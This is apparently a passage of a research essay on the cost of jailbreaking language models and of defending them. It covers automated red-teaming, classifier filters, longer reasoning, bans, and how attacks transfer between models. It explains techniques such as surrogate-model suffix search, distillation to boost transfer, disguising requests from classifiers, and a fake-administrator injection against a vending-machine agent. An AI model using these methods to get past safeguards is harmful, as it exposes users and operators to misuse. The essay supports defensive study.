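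OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can require hundreds of tool calls. Unlike some jailbreaks, this one barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could initially solve 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the attacker could solve none.

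Much of that strengthening took place outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the jailbreaks from the search to improve the system around GPT-5.6. A developer can therefore benefit from automated attack discovery without training the main model on the results.

The zero applies only to that one jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of pre-launch testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

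Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An outsider would probably need much longer. In July, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when they searched random combinations of known techniques. Even so, in a few hours of work, experts found weaknesses that 700,000 GPU-hours of search had left open, so GPU-hours are a poor guide to how thoroughly a developer has explored the possible attacks.

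For Astra, OpenAI counted about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours for one part of its automated search. This figure includes only the compute used to run the target model, not the attackers, so it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than before. Known jailbreaks produced no qualifying software exploits, but the search for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

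### The developer's head start

A developer has other advantages over outside attackers besides access to its own model's weights. OpenAI's testers could also read Astra's private reasoning and safeguard policies. Outsiders don't know which attacks the developer has already trained on, so they may waste compute rediscovering them. A developer can also keep its best attacker to itself, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

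The developer can also attack the model for months before anyone else has access, and postpone the release if the results are bad. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

The usual reply is that attackers can adapt after a model becomes public. They can study how it behaves and design attacks around its particular defenses, possibly using AI models that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. They also need to find only one weakness that the developer missed.

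Suppose a model has 1,000 weaknesses that are equally easy to find, and the developer uses its head start to fix 990 of them before release. An attacker who searches at random then needs about 100 times as long to find the first one. That delay could deter someone who wants a single forbidden answer. It would matter less to a well-funded group that can use one universal jailbreak thousands of times, or to an attacker who knows where the developer's search was weakest.

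The developer can also update its defenses after release, and OpenAI says it runs automated red teaming throughout deployment. Success then depends on whether the developer finds and fixes new weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

### Agents that design the defense

GPT-Red automates the search for attacks and supplies the examples that defenders learn from. OpenAI's researchers still designed the self-play algorithm, and people chose how to turn the results into a defense. In Mao and colleagues' work on coding agents, the system likewise discovered the attacks and the researchers wrote the patches.

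An AI agent could in principle design defenses through the same loop of experiments that *Claudini*'s agent used to design attacks, but defenses are harder to score. One success shows that an attack works, while a defense has to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. An agent that tested each new defense only against old attacks could get a high score by teaching the model to recognize those attacks. To get a trustworthy score, the agent would have to run a new attack search against every candidate defense and check that the model still did useful work.

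If each of those searches took 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, as OpenAI's jailbreak search did, testing 100 candidate defenses would take 3 × 10^25 FLOPs. *Claudini*'s 100 experiments on the safeguard model took about 10^17 FLOPs. A practical system would need much smaller searches whose results predict how well a defense would withstand a large one.

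## Filters, run-time reasoning and patching as alternatives to training

Instead of retraining the main model, a developer can screen messages with a separate classifier, let the model reason for longer before it answers, or patch jailbreaks as they appear and ban the people who use them. Unlike a training run, screening and extra reasoning take more compute as traffic grows.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

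Anthropic has published the most detail about a filter of this kind, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers produced more by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. They used this data to train two classifiers, one of which reads the user's message. The other reads the reply as the main model writes it, estimates after every token whether the whole reply will be harmful, and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

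Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty program to break a prototype. Participants had to find one method that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version, which the bounty program did not test. That version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

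*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later testing, attackers got past this design by disguising a request or an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that saw only that half of the conversation. The disguises also made the model less useful to attackers. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

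The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the request. It used 50% more compute, so they then added a first stage that needs less compute, screens every conversation and passes on only suspicious ones. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes as it generates text. On a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would use about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

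| System | Compute (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. Testers found one after 30 hours, and it counts as a universal jailbreak in the loose sense that it works on most of the questions. Anthropic's statement that testers found no universal jailbreak relies on a stricter sense, since nobody got all eight answers from the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

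These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or no vulnerabilities about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

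The filter came to need nearly 30 times less compute, apparently without becoming noticeably weaker. Its robustness seems to have depended more on the information the classifier received than on how much compute it used. Doubling an existing filter's compute would probably help less than improving its design again.

OpenAI's filter for GPT-5.6 also has two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then judges the ones that do. OpenAI found that the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk activity in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity on deliberately difficult test cases. The company also accepted more wrongful blocking in cybersecurity and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

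### Comparing a filter with a training run

Cunningham and colleagues report that the new filter uses 3.5% as much compute as the older one. If the older filter added 23.7% to the compute for each query, as in Sharma and colleagues' system, the new one adds about 0.83%.

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and a typical query of 2,000 tokens, which needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOPs. If a filter adds a fraction f to every query and a training run takes D FLOPs, the filter has used as much compute as the training after n queries, where

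n = D / (f × 4 × 10^14)

For D, the table uses 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, about the size of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

| Filter overhead | FLOPs added per query | Queries until the filter matches the training run | Time at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 9.5 × 10^13 | 3.2 billion | 3 days |
| 0.83% | 3.3 × 10^12 | 90 billion | 3 months |

If training and filtering gave the same protection, a company with a billion queries a day should prefer training to the older filter almost immediately. A company with a million queries a day could run the newer filter for about 250 years before it used as much compute as the training. But the training has to be repeated for each new model. If a developer replaces its model every two months and handles a billion queries a day, the newer filter would use 2 × 10^23 FLOPs in that time, a third less than one training run. Probes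 also need retraining for each model, but this takes little compute.

Nearly all of the filter's compute goes to screening honest users' queries. If one query in a million is an attack, the newer filter uses about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs per attack screened, some 8,300 times the compute needed to run the attacker's query. Despite this high ratio, the filter's total compute hardly changes when attackers search harder. If they double their queries from one in a million to two, it rises by about a millionth. Adversarial training lacks this advantage when the slope is below 1. The filter may still become less effective as attackers learn to avoid it, and the extra compute it uses as traffic grows doesn't prevent that.

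Agents make screening harder. Mia and colleagues found that a defense can block an unsafe final reply while the agent's plans, memory or use of tools remain compromised. A filter for agents therefore has to check the agent's steps as well as its final reply. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work that outside customers do with GPT-6 Astra for misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

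### Why old attacks are a poor test

Many defenses look nearly perfect when their designers test them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. They attacked the defenses with adaptive methods, including reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

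Two defenses that use extra prompting to keep an agent on the user's task had let through as little as 1% of known injections, and automated search raised that to more than 95%. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign, the adversarially trained model that *Claudini*'s methods also broke, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%. The attacker in those tests could see each filter's confidence score, which a real service would normally hide. Keeping its design secret gave another defense, MELON, only limited protection, since search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% with it.

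A fixed list of prompts provides little information about scaling because it involves no search for attacks against the defense under test. It measures success at a single point, where the attacker uses almost no compute beyond what it takes to send old prompts. Two defenses could each stop 99% of the list, yet an adaptive attacker might need 10^15 FLOPs to reach 50% success against one and 10^21 against the other. If the developer also trains on the list, the measured success rate can fall to zero while the compute needed for a new attack stays the same, which means the offense-defense slope is zero.

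The same caution applies to the 95% refusal rate for Anthropic's early classifiers, because the held-out attacks were not adapted to the classifiers either. The hours of human red teaming are better evidence, because people change their approach when an attack fails. In Nasr and colleagues' study, people collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

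But Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of compute and tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much compute it took, so their study does not measure a slope. They argue that a defense that falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours does not offer cryptographic-style security. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but a developer who only wants to make abuse unprofitable might be satisfied with a defense that takes a day on a cluster to break, provided that the attacker has to repeat the work often. Nasr and colleagues also see practical value in filters that stop unsophisticated attackers.

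### Reasoning for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one set of experiments, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length their success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. With more reasoning, instructions that attackers hid in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

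The gains against human attackers were smaller. Forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three levels in between differed little from one another. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

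Counting attempts understates how much extra reasoning helps against jailbreaks, because each attempt also takes more compute. Suppose the highest level uses four times as much compute per reply as the lowest. The attacker needs about twice as many attempts, each taking four times as much compute, so the compute per success rises about eightfold. The developer's compute rises only fourfold, which gives a slope of about 1.5. But the developer also has to run the longer reasoning for all its honest users. With prompt injection, longer replies don't increase the attacker's compute per attempt, because the victim's account pays for the reasoning.

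Some attacks still worked. When the rules were ambiguous, an AI attacker with up to 25 attempts succeeded easily at every level of reasoning, often by rewording a request so that an answer no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the policy and the program that graded the replies. Either way, more reasoning does not help a model apply an unclear rule. An attacker with the weights could also feed in number sequences that match no real text, and enough of these defeated the model at every level tested. Some prompts also induced the models, especially o1-mini, to reason less, but developers can easily detect unusually short reasoning.

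Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But when the attacker could read the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. This is plausibly because a longer chain of reasoning has more places where forbidden material can appear. A developer that shows users the full reasoning could therefore pay for extra compute and end up with a less secure system.

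*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that even light fine-tuning on attacked data increases this benefit. A developer whose model has had no adversarial training should therefore probably do some before paying for longer reasoning on every query. But unlike a filter, longer reasoning tends to give honest users better answers, so a developer may want to pay for much of it anyway.

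### Patches, query limits and bans

Patching shortens the time an attacker can use a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the attacker uses it 100 times a day. If it works for 100 days, each use takes 2.5 seconds of search time. If the developer patches it after two days, each use takes about two minutes, or 50 times as much. The developer's work grows with the number of jailbreaks it has to fix, but hardly at all with traffic.

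A patch may stop only the attack that prompted it, as UK AISI expected of OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6. Developers have to notice a jailbreak before they can patch it, so an attacker who uses one sparingly may keep it longer. Old weaknesses can return when a company trains a new model, which is why OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

Query limits slow attackers who need many attempts. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 198 days to make the 198,000 attempts in Cunningham and colleagues' last test. An attacker with 198 accounts could finish in a day, so the limit works only as well as the checks that stop one person from opening many accounts.

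Bans force attackers to replace accounts as their attempts fail, but a strict policy would also ban honest users. If a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of queries at random, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 39% chance of at least one refusal and about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more. A developer could therefore ban accounts after five refusals, and an attacker whose search triggers 10,000 refusals would need 2,000 accounts. In practice, wrong refusals are not random, and a biologist would get far more of them than a novelist. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" and uses milder measures first, such as extra monitoring or an invitation to apply for verified access. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from flagged users.

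Account bans matter most for long tasks. OpenAI argues that if every step of a cyberattack needs its own jailbreak, the effort an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds only if a failure forces the attacker to start again. In an operation with 20 steps and a 50% chance of success at each, an attacker who can retry failed steps needs about 40 attempts in all. If the first failure ends the operation, because the developer closes the account and the work is lost, only about one operation in a million succeeds. An attacker with a reliable universal jailbreak doesn't face this exponential growth, because the same jailbreak works at every step.

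### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI tests these defenses together, as they run in real products, and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts broke the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the later model's. The newer figures in the table come from The Decoder's report on the GPT-5.5 test and OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 tests.

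| Model | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in the 2025 comparison | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later model in the 2025 comparison | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

The roughly 40-fold increase in expert hours shows that developers can make attacks much harder in a short time. It would imply a slope above 1 if defense compute rose less than 40-fold between the two models, but UK AISI doesn't report how much compute the developers used for defense, and expert hours can't be compared directly with FLOPs.

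The improvement was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Cybersecurity is probably harder to defend than biology, so the 2026 cybersecurity figures do not show that progress has stalled. Filters can block dangerous biology without inconveniencing many people, whereas much legitimate security work looks like an attack.

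Outsiders would usually need longer than these experts did, both for GPT-5.6 and for other models. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defenses so that testers could probe the others separately. The experts' hours also exclude any time an attacker would lose to bans and patches.

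In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how hard models were to break. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defenses matters far more. It credits the progress against biological misuse to a combination of safety training, real-time monitoring and faster patching, but its tests don't separate their effects.

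Most of these defenses do not protect open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, the developer has no account to ban, and a patch does not reach copies that people already have. Davies estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The only protection that stays with a downloaded copy is what the developer trained into the weights, and users can cheaply remove the trained refusals.

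## How far an attack found on one model works on others

Open-weight models affect the security of closed ones because an attacker can develop an attack on a downloaded model and then try it on a commercial service. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on, called the surrogate. If attacks transfer often, an attacker can break many models with one search, while each developer still has to build its own defense.

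### Inputs, techniques and algorithms

The work an attacker has to do on each new model depends on what carries over from the first. An input that carries over only has to be sent again. A technique, such as disguising a request as a programming task, still needs a new prompt. With an algorithm such as GCG, the attacker has to repeat the search on every target, with whatever access the algorithm requires. If inventing the algorithm takes F FLOPs and each search takes A, attacking M models takes F + MA. If one input works on all of them, the total is only F + A, plus the small amount of compute needed to send it.

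Fixed attack prompts sometimes keep working for a long time. In *Security Stress Test*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports that an older bypass worked unchanged on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers of closed models tend to patch widely circulated attacks, so Timm and colleagues mostly avoided copying public prompts word for word. They rebuilt the underlying techniques as 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks.

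Of the 500 attacks that experts assembled, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks were universal against both. At least half of the attacks that broke Gemini also broke Grok, and at least 30% of those that broke Grok also broke Gemini, though not necessarily on the same topics. None of the 500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The transfer rate depends on the pair of models, so a rate measured on two weak models does not show how often attacks transfer to a strong one.

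Explanations and search procedures can also transfer between models. Mao and colleagues' explanations of why attacks work were nearly as effective on a second open-weight model. Franco's (2026) tree search got answers from both Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, where fixed templates almost never worked, but it had to run new queries on each model. The algorithms in *Claudini* transferred from models with about 7 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, but the attacker still needed the larger model's weights to produce each attack.

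### A small surrogate against a larger model

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B for up to ten steps per request, then tested the finished strings on Qwen3-8B, an open model that stood in for a closed service. The strings succeeded on 15% of 200 harmful requests, compared with 99% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Success rose quickly over the first few steps and then stopped improving. The researchers conclude that the quality of the strings and the target's resistance limit success, so more compute would not raise it further.

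Searching on a smaller surrogate model can still save compute. A GCG step on a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes about a sixteenth of the compute of a step on one with 8 billion. If the attack transfers for 15% of requests, an attacker needs 6.7 searches on average for each request broken, which together take about 42% of the compute of one equally long search on the larger model. The surrogate would therefore use less compute per success even if the direct search always worked. It would not help an attacker who wants an answer to one of the other 85% of requests.

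Ten steps is a short search, so the plateau may not hold for longer ones. In these experiments, a search normally ends as soon as the attacked model complies. If that rule also applied here, most searches ended once the tiny surrogate complied, and the extra budget did not strengthen the strings. The two models also come from the same developer, and strings might transfer less well between developers.

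It is also unclear which surrogate model produced the strings. The paper's description of its models names an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, while its results name Qwen2.5-0.5B. If it was Tulu 3, the saving in compute disappears.

### Why attacks transfer

Two models may share a weakness because they were trained on the same data, because one was trained to imitate the other's outputs (distillation), or because they represent text in similar ways internally. These explanations overlap, since shared data and distillation could both make the models' representations more similar.

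Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the role of representations in transfer on 20 open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The similarity score is

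m = (neighbor links found in both models) / (neighbor links found in either model)

If 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbors are the same in both models, m is 60/140, or 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, safety training that changes only how a model responds to sensitive topics should have little effect on the score.

The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Transfer here is the probability that a prompt that broke the target had scored higher on the source than a prompt that failed. A high value means that an attacker can use the source to pick out the most promising prompts, even if few of them work. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

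Similar models could differ from dissimilar ones in other ways that affect transfer, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the student's own refusals to keep it safe. This raised the similarity between Gemma-2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B from 0.28 to 0.42. After the training, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred better to the teacher in all three pairs tested, as did new strings optimized on the student.

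This experiment is the strongest evidence for a cause of transfer, and it suggests that closed models are vulnerable too. The teacher answered only harmless questions, so a company that watches for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag. If the answers average 300 tokens and cost $10 per million tokens, 52,000 of them cost about $160. But the teachers in the experiment were open models without outside filters. A string that overcomes a commercial model's refusals would still have to get past its classifiers.

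A surrogate's resemblance to the target probably matters more than its general ability. *Security Stress Test* describes open-weight models as approaching the capabilities of leading closed ones. This would make them better surrogates for closed models if models with similar abilities also have similar representations, but Angell and colleagues did not test that on closed models.

The evidence on shared training data is less direct. Distilling one member of a model family into another barely changed how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues note that smaller members often learn from the same data as the larger ones, or from the larger ones' outputs, so they may already be as similar as their sizes allow. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different text, then compare how well attacks transfer between them.

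Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at what the strings do inside a model. They used the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A string's push is

push = a·v − a′·v

where v is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the request alone and a′ is the activation with the string added. A large push means that the string moves the model further from refusing.

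The researchers generated 10,000 GCG strings for each of four open models. Strings that pushed the model further away from refusal were more likely to work on requests other than the one they came from. Strings also worked more often on requests that triggered a weaker refusal to begin with. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted very little about whether a string that worked on one would work on the other.

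Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on one model, but its explanation also fits a comparison of two models. Strings from Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama. A string that overcomes a strong refusal can probably overcome a weaker model's refusal too. Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better is consistent with this.

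### From a simulation to a live vending machine

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, shows how well an attack can carry over to a real system and how specific it can be to one model. The target in the live test was an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation of it, where it could try attacks and watch the agent's actions.

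After many attempts in the simulation, GPT-Red sent the live agent a message with invented metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red met all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result.

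Besides saving compute, the simulation let GPT-Red fail repeatedly without alerting the operator or losing an account, so query limits and bans on the live system would have done little to stop it. An outside attacker would first have to build a close enough simulation, which could be the hardest part. Because there was only one target and the simulated agent closely mirrored it, the case doesn't show how often attacks transfer between different models.

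In the paper on GPT-Red, Wallace reports that an early version of GPT-Red attacked nine different defender models, and the researchers then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer. GPT-Red could query each defender as it worked, so it had little need for attacks that worked on all of them. The result may therefore understate how well its attacks could transfer if it were trained to find ones that do.

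In another test, the researchers took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them against GPT models it had not trained against. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, which fits the pattern that attacks transfer from harder targets to easier ones.

### Claims of one jailbreak for every model

Davies reported in 2025 that UK AISI's team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. The team could have used a different attack on each model, so this result doesn't show that one jailbreak worked on all of them. If the attacks differed, each developer could fix its own model's weakness without affecting the other models.

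In July 2026, a claim circulated that a single technique worked on all the leading models, but nobody appears to have published a test that would confirm it. The closest evidence comes from Timm and colleagues, who tested four leading models in the week of July 13 and found that none of their 1,500 attacks was universal against all four.

The test by Timm and colleagues can't rule out a technique that breaks all four models. None of the 1,000 random combinations they tried worked, but the true share that works could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations. They also excluded methods that query the target and adapt to its replies, so an algorithm might break all four models even if no fixed prompt did.

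It can also be hard to settle whether an attack worked on a single model. In June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published what he described as a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post showed only that the model could be coaxed into continuing after it had refused. Anthropic considers an attack a true jailbreak only if it bypasses the separate classifiers and gives meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack.

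0DIN, which catalogs jailbreaks, counted 11 that worked on Fable 5, down from 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. It had to stop testing Fable 5 early, so the true number may be higher. A claim that one technique breaks every model could be true if any reply after a refusal counts as success, but false if only detailed help with a weapon counts.

### Spreading the cost of a search

Suppose a search costs S, there are M equally vulnerable models, and an attack that works on its source has a probability t of working on each of the others. One search then breaks 1 + (M − 1)t models on average, so over many searches the cost per broken model is

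S / (1 + (M − 1)t)

With ten models and a transfer rate of 0.15, one search breaks 2.35 models on average, so the attacker needs 2.35 times fewer searches than if each model were attacked separately. The table gives this reduction for other values.

| Transfer rate t | 4 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.45 | 2.35 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

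The 0.15 figure, from Ehghaghi and colleagues, is the share of harmful requests on which attack strings found on one model worked on one other model. Applying it to ten models assumes that every pair would behave like that one, so 2.35 is an illustration.

The formula also leaves out the cost q of trying the attack on another model. An attacker who already has an attack expects to pay q/t for each further model it breaks, which is cheaper than a new search if q is less than tS. If a search costs $278, the average Timm and colleagues estimated for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the transfer rate is 0.15, each try can cost up to about $42. Sending a finished prompt usually costs far less.

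Transfer can be less valuable than the formula suggests because some models are more vulnerable than others. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini, or $336 in total. Even if every jailbreak found on Gemini also worked on Grok, the attacker would save only the $58, or 17%. Attacks transfer most easily to weak models, which are cheap to attack anyway. Transferring an attack from a weak model to a strong one would save much more, but the experiments suggest this is less common.

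Many attackers need to break only one model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that someone refused by one company can try another. Its cost estimates for a universal jailbreak range from $24 for Grok in its weakest domain, cybersecurity, to more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or Sol, if one exists for them at all. The weakest model that is capable enough to help sets the cost for this attacker, and whether the attack also works on other models hardly matters.

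Transfer matters much more for prompt injection, because the attacker can't choose which model the victim uses. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page visited by agents running on ten models, with a tenth of the agents on each. If the injection works on the model it was found on and has a 15% chance of working on each of the others, it will work on 23.5% of the agents on average. Without transfer, it would work on 10%.

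### How developers can share costs

Ten developers who work separately pay for ten searches and may find some of the same weaknesses. If they share what they find, the same formula applies to them. A search that costs S finds a weakness in 1 + (M − 1)t models on average, so with ten models and a transfer rate of 0.15, the cost per weakness found falls by a factor of 2.35. Sharing can therefore cancel the attacker's cost advantage, although each developer still has to make its own fixes and an attacker needs only one weakness that every developer missed.

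Developers could also share the attacks they find for use in training. In Howe and colleagues' adversarial training, at least 98% of the compute went to finding attacks. Suppose ten developers working separately would each use D FLOPs, for a total of 10D. If attacks found on any model were equally useful for training all the others, the developers could run one search and the total would fall to about 1.2D. If only 15% of attacks worked on each of the other models, the total would be about 4.4D, or more if the developers often found the same attacks. The savings may be smaller still, because training on one kind of attack protects less well against unfamiliar ones.

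A filter that reads only text is easier to share because it doesn't depend on the main model's internals. Angell and colleagues recommend such external safeguards partly because developers can audit and upgrade them separately. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the open-weight classifier that *Claudini*'s agent attacked. The linear probes that made Anthropic's filter efficient are harder to reuse on other models because they read a particular model's activations.

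But if ten models rely on the same filter and one attack gets past it on all of them, the attacker's cost per model falls tenfold, compared with 2.35-fold for ten separate defenses at a transfer rate of 0.15. The shared filter would have to cost about 4.3 times as much to break as each separate defense to leave the attacker no better off. Ten developers might achieve that by pooling their budgets, but it depends on whether more spending makes the filter stronger.

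Sharing designs avoids some of this risk. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards draws on defenses that some developers already run, including separate input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal signals. Other developers can copy the approach and train their own versions, which saves them much of the work of figuring out what to build. The best-defended models took more than a year of steady investment, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Separately trained filters may still share blind spots if they learn from the same data.

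### When diversity helps

Differences between models lower the transfer rate, which protects users against a single injection that works on every agent. A company could get some of this benefit by having a different model check an agent's actions, so that an attacker has to fool both. A checker that always shared the agent's weaknesses would stop no attack that worked on the agent, but if such an attack had a 15% chance of also working on the checker, the check would stop it 85% of the time.

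Diversity among models helps less against someone who wants dangerous information and can choose any model. If each of ten capable models independently has a 10% chance of being easy to jailbreak, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. Adding more models raises that probability, even though each new attack works on fewer of them.

Models may also become less diverse without anyone intending it. Angell and colleagues cite the "platonic representation hypothesis" that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on similar representations of the world. If so, attacks could transfer more often as models improve, and companies that train on the outputs of rivals' models would speed this up. Safety training could counter this trend, since the same attacks that broke Grok and Gemini hundreds of times never produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol.

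## Economic models of attackers and defenders

Each weakness a developer fixes is one fewer for attackers to find. How much this helps depends on how many weaknesses remain and whether the fixes last. Security researchers have argued about this for ordinary software since at least 2001, and their models help explain when a defender can expect to catch up.

### One flaw against a million

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) imagines a product with 1 million bugs, each of which takes an average of 1 billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who wants to break into the British Army's computers, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends them, has 10 million hours. In the first year Paddy finds one bug. Anderson has Brian find 100,000, so there is only a 10% chance that Brian has already found Paddy's bug.

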